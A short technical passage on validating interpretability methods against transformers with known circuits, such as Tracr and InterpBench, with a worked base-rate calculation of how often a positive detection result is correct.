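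Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, so its users know where the network stores each intermediate variable and which later steps use it. Compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, addresses this with transformers trained to follow known circuits. The training uses interchange interventions, which could give methods based on the same interventions an advantage.

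For connectedness, one could build some networks that use the concept and others that only store it, then count how often each method is right. Suppose a method detects use in 90% of the networks that use the concept and wrongly reports it in 20% of those that don't. If only a quarter of decodable concepts are used, a positive result is correct with probability

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 60%.

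Requiring a second method with the same error rates to agree would raise this to 87%, provided the two methods' errors are independent. Erasure and interchange along the same fitted direction would not meet that condition, because a flaw in the direction could cause errors in both.
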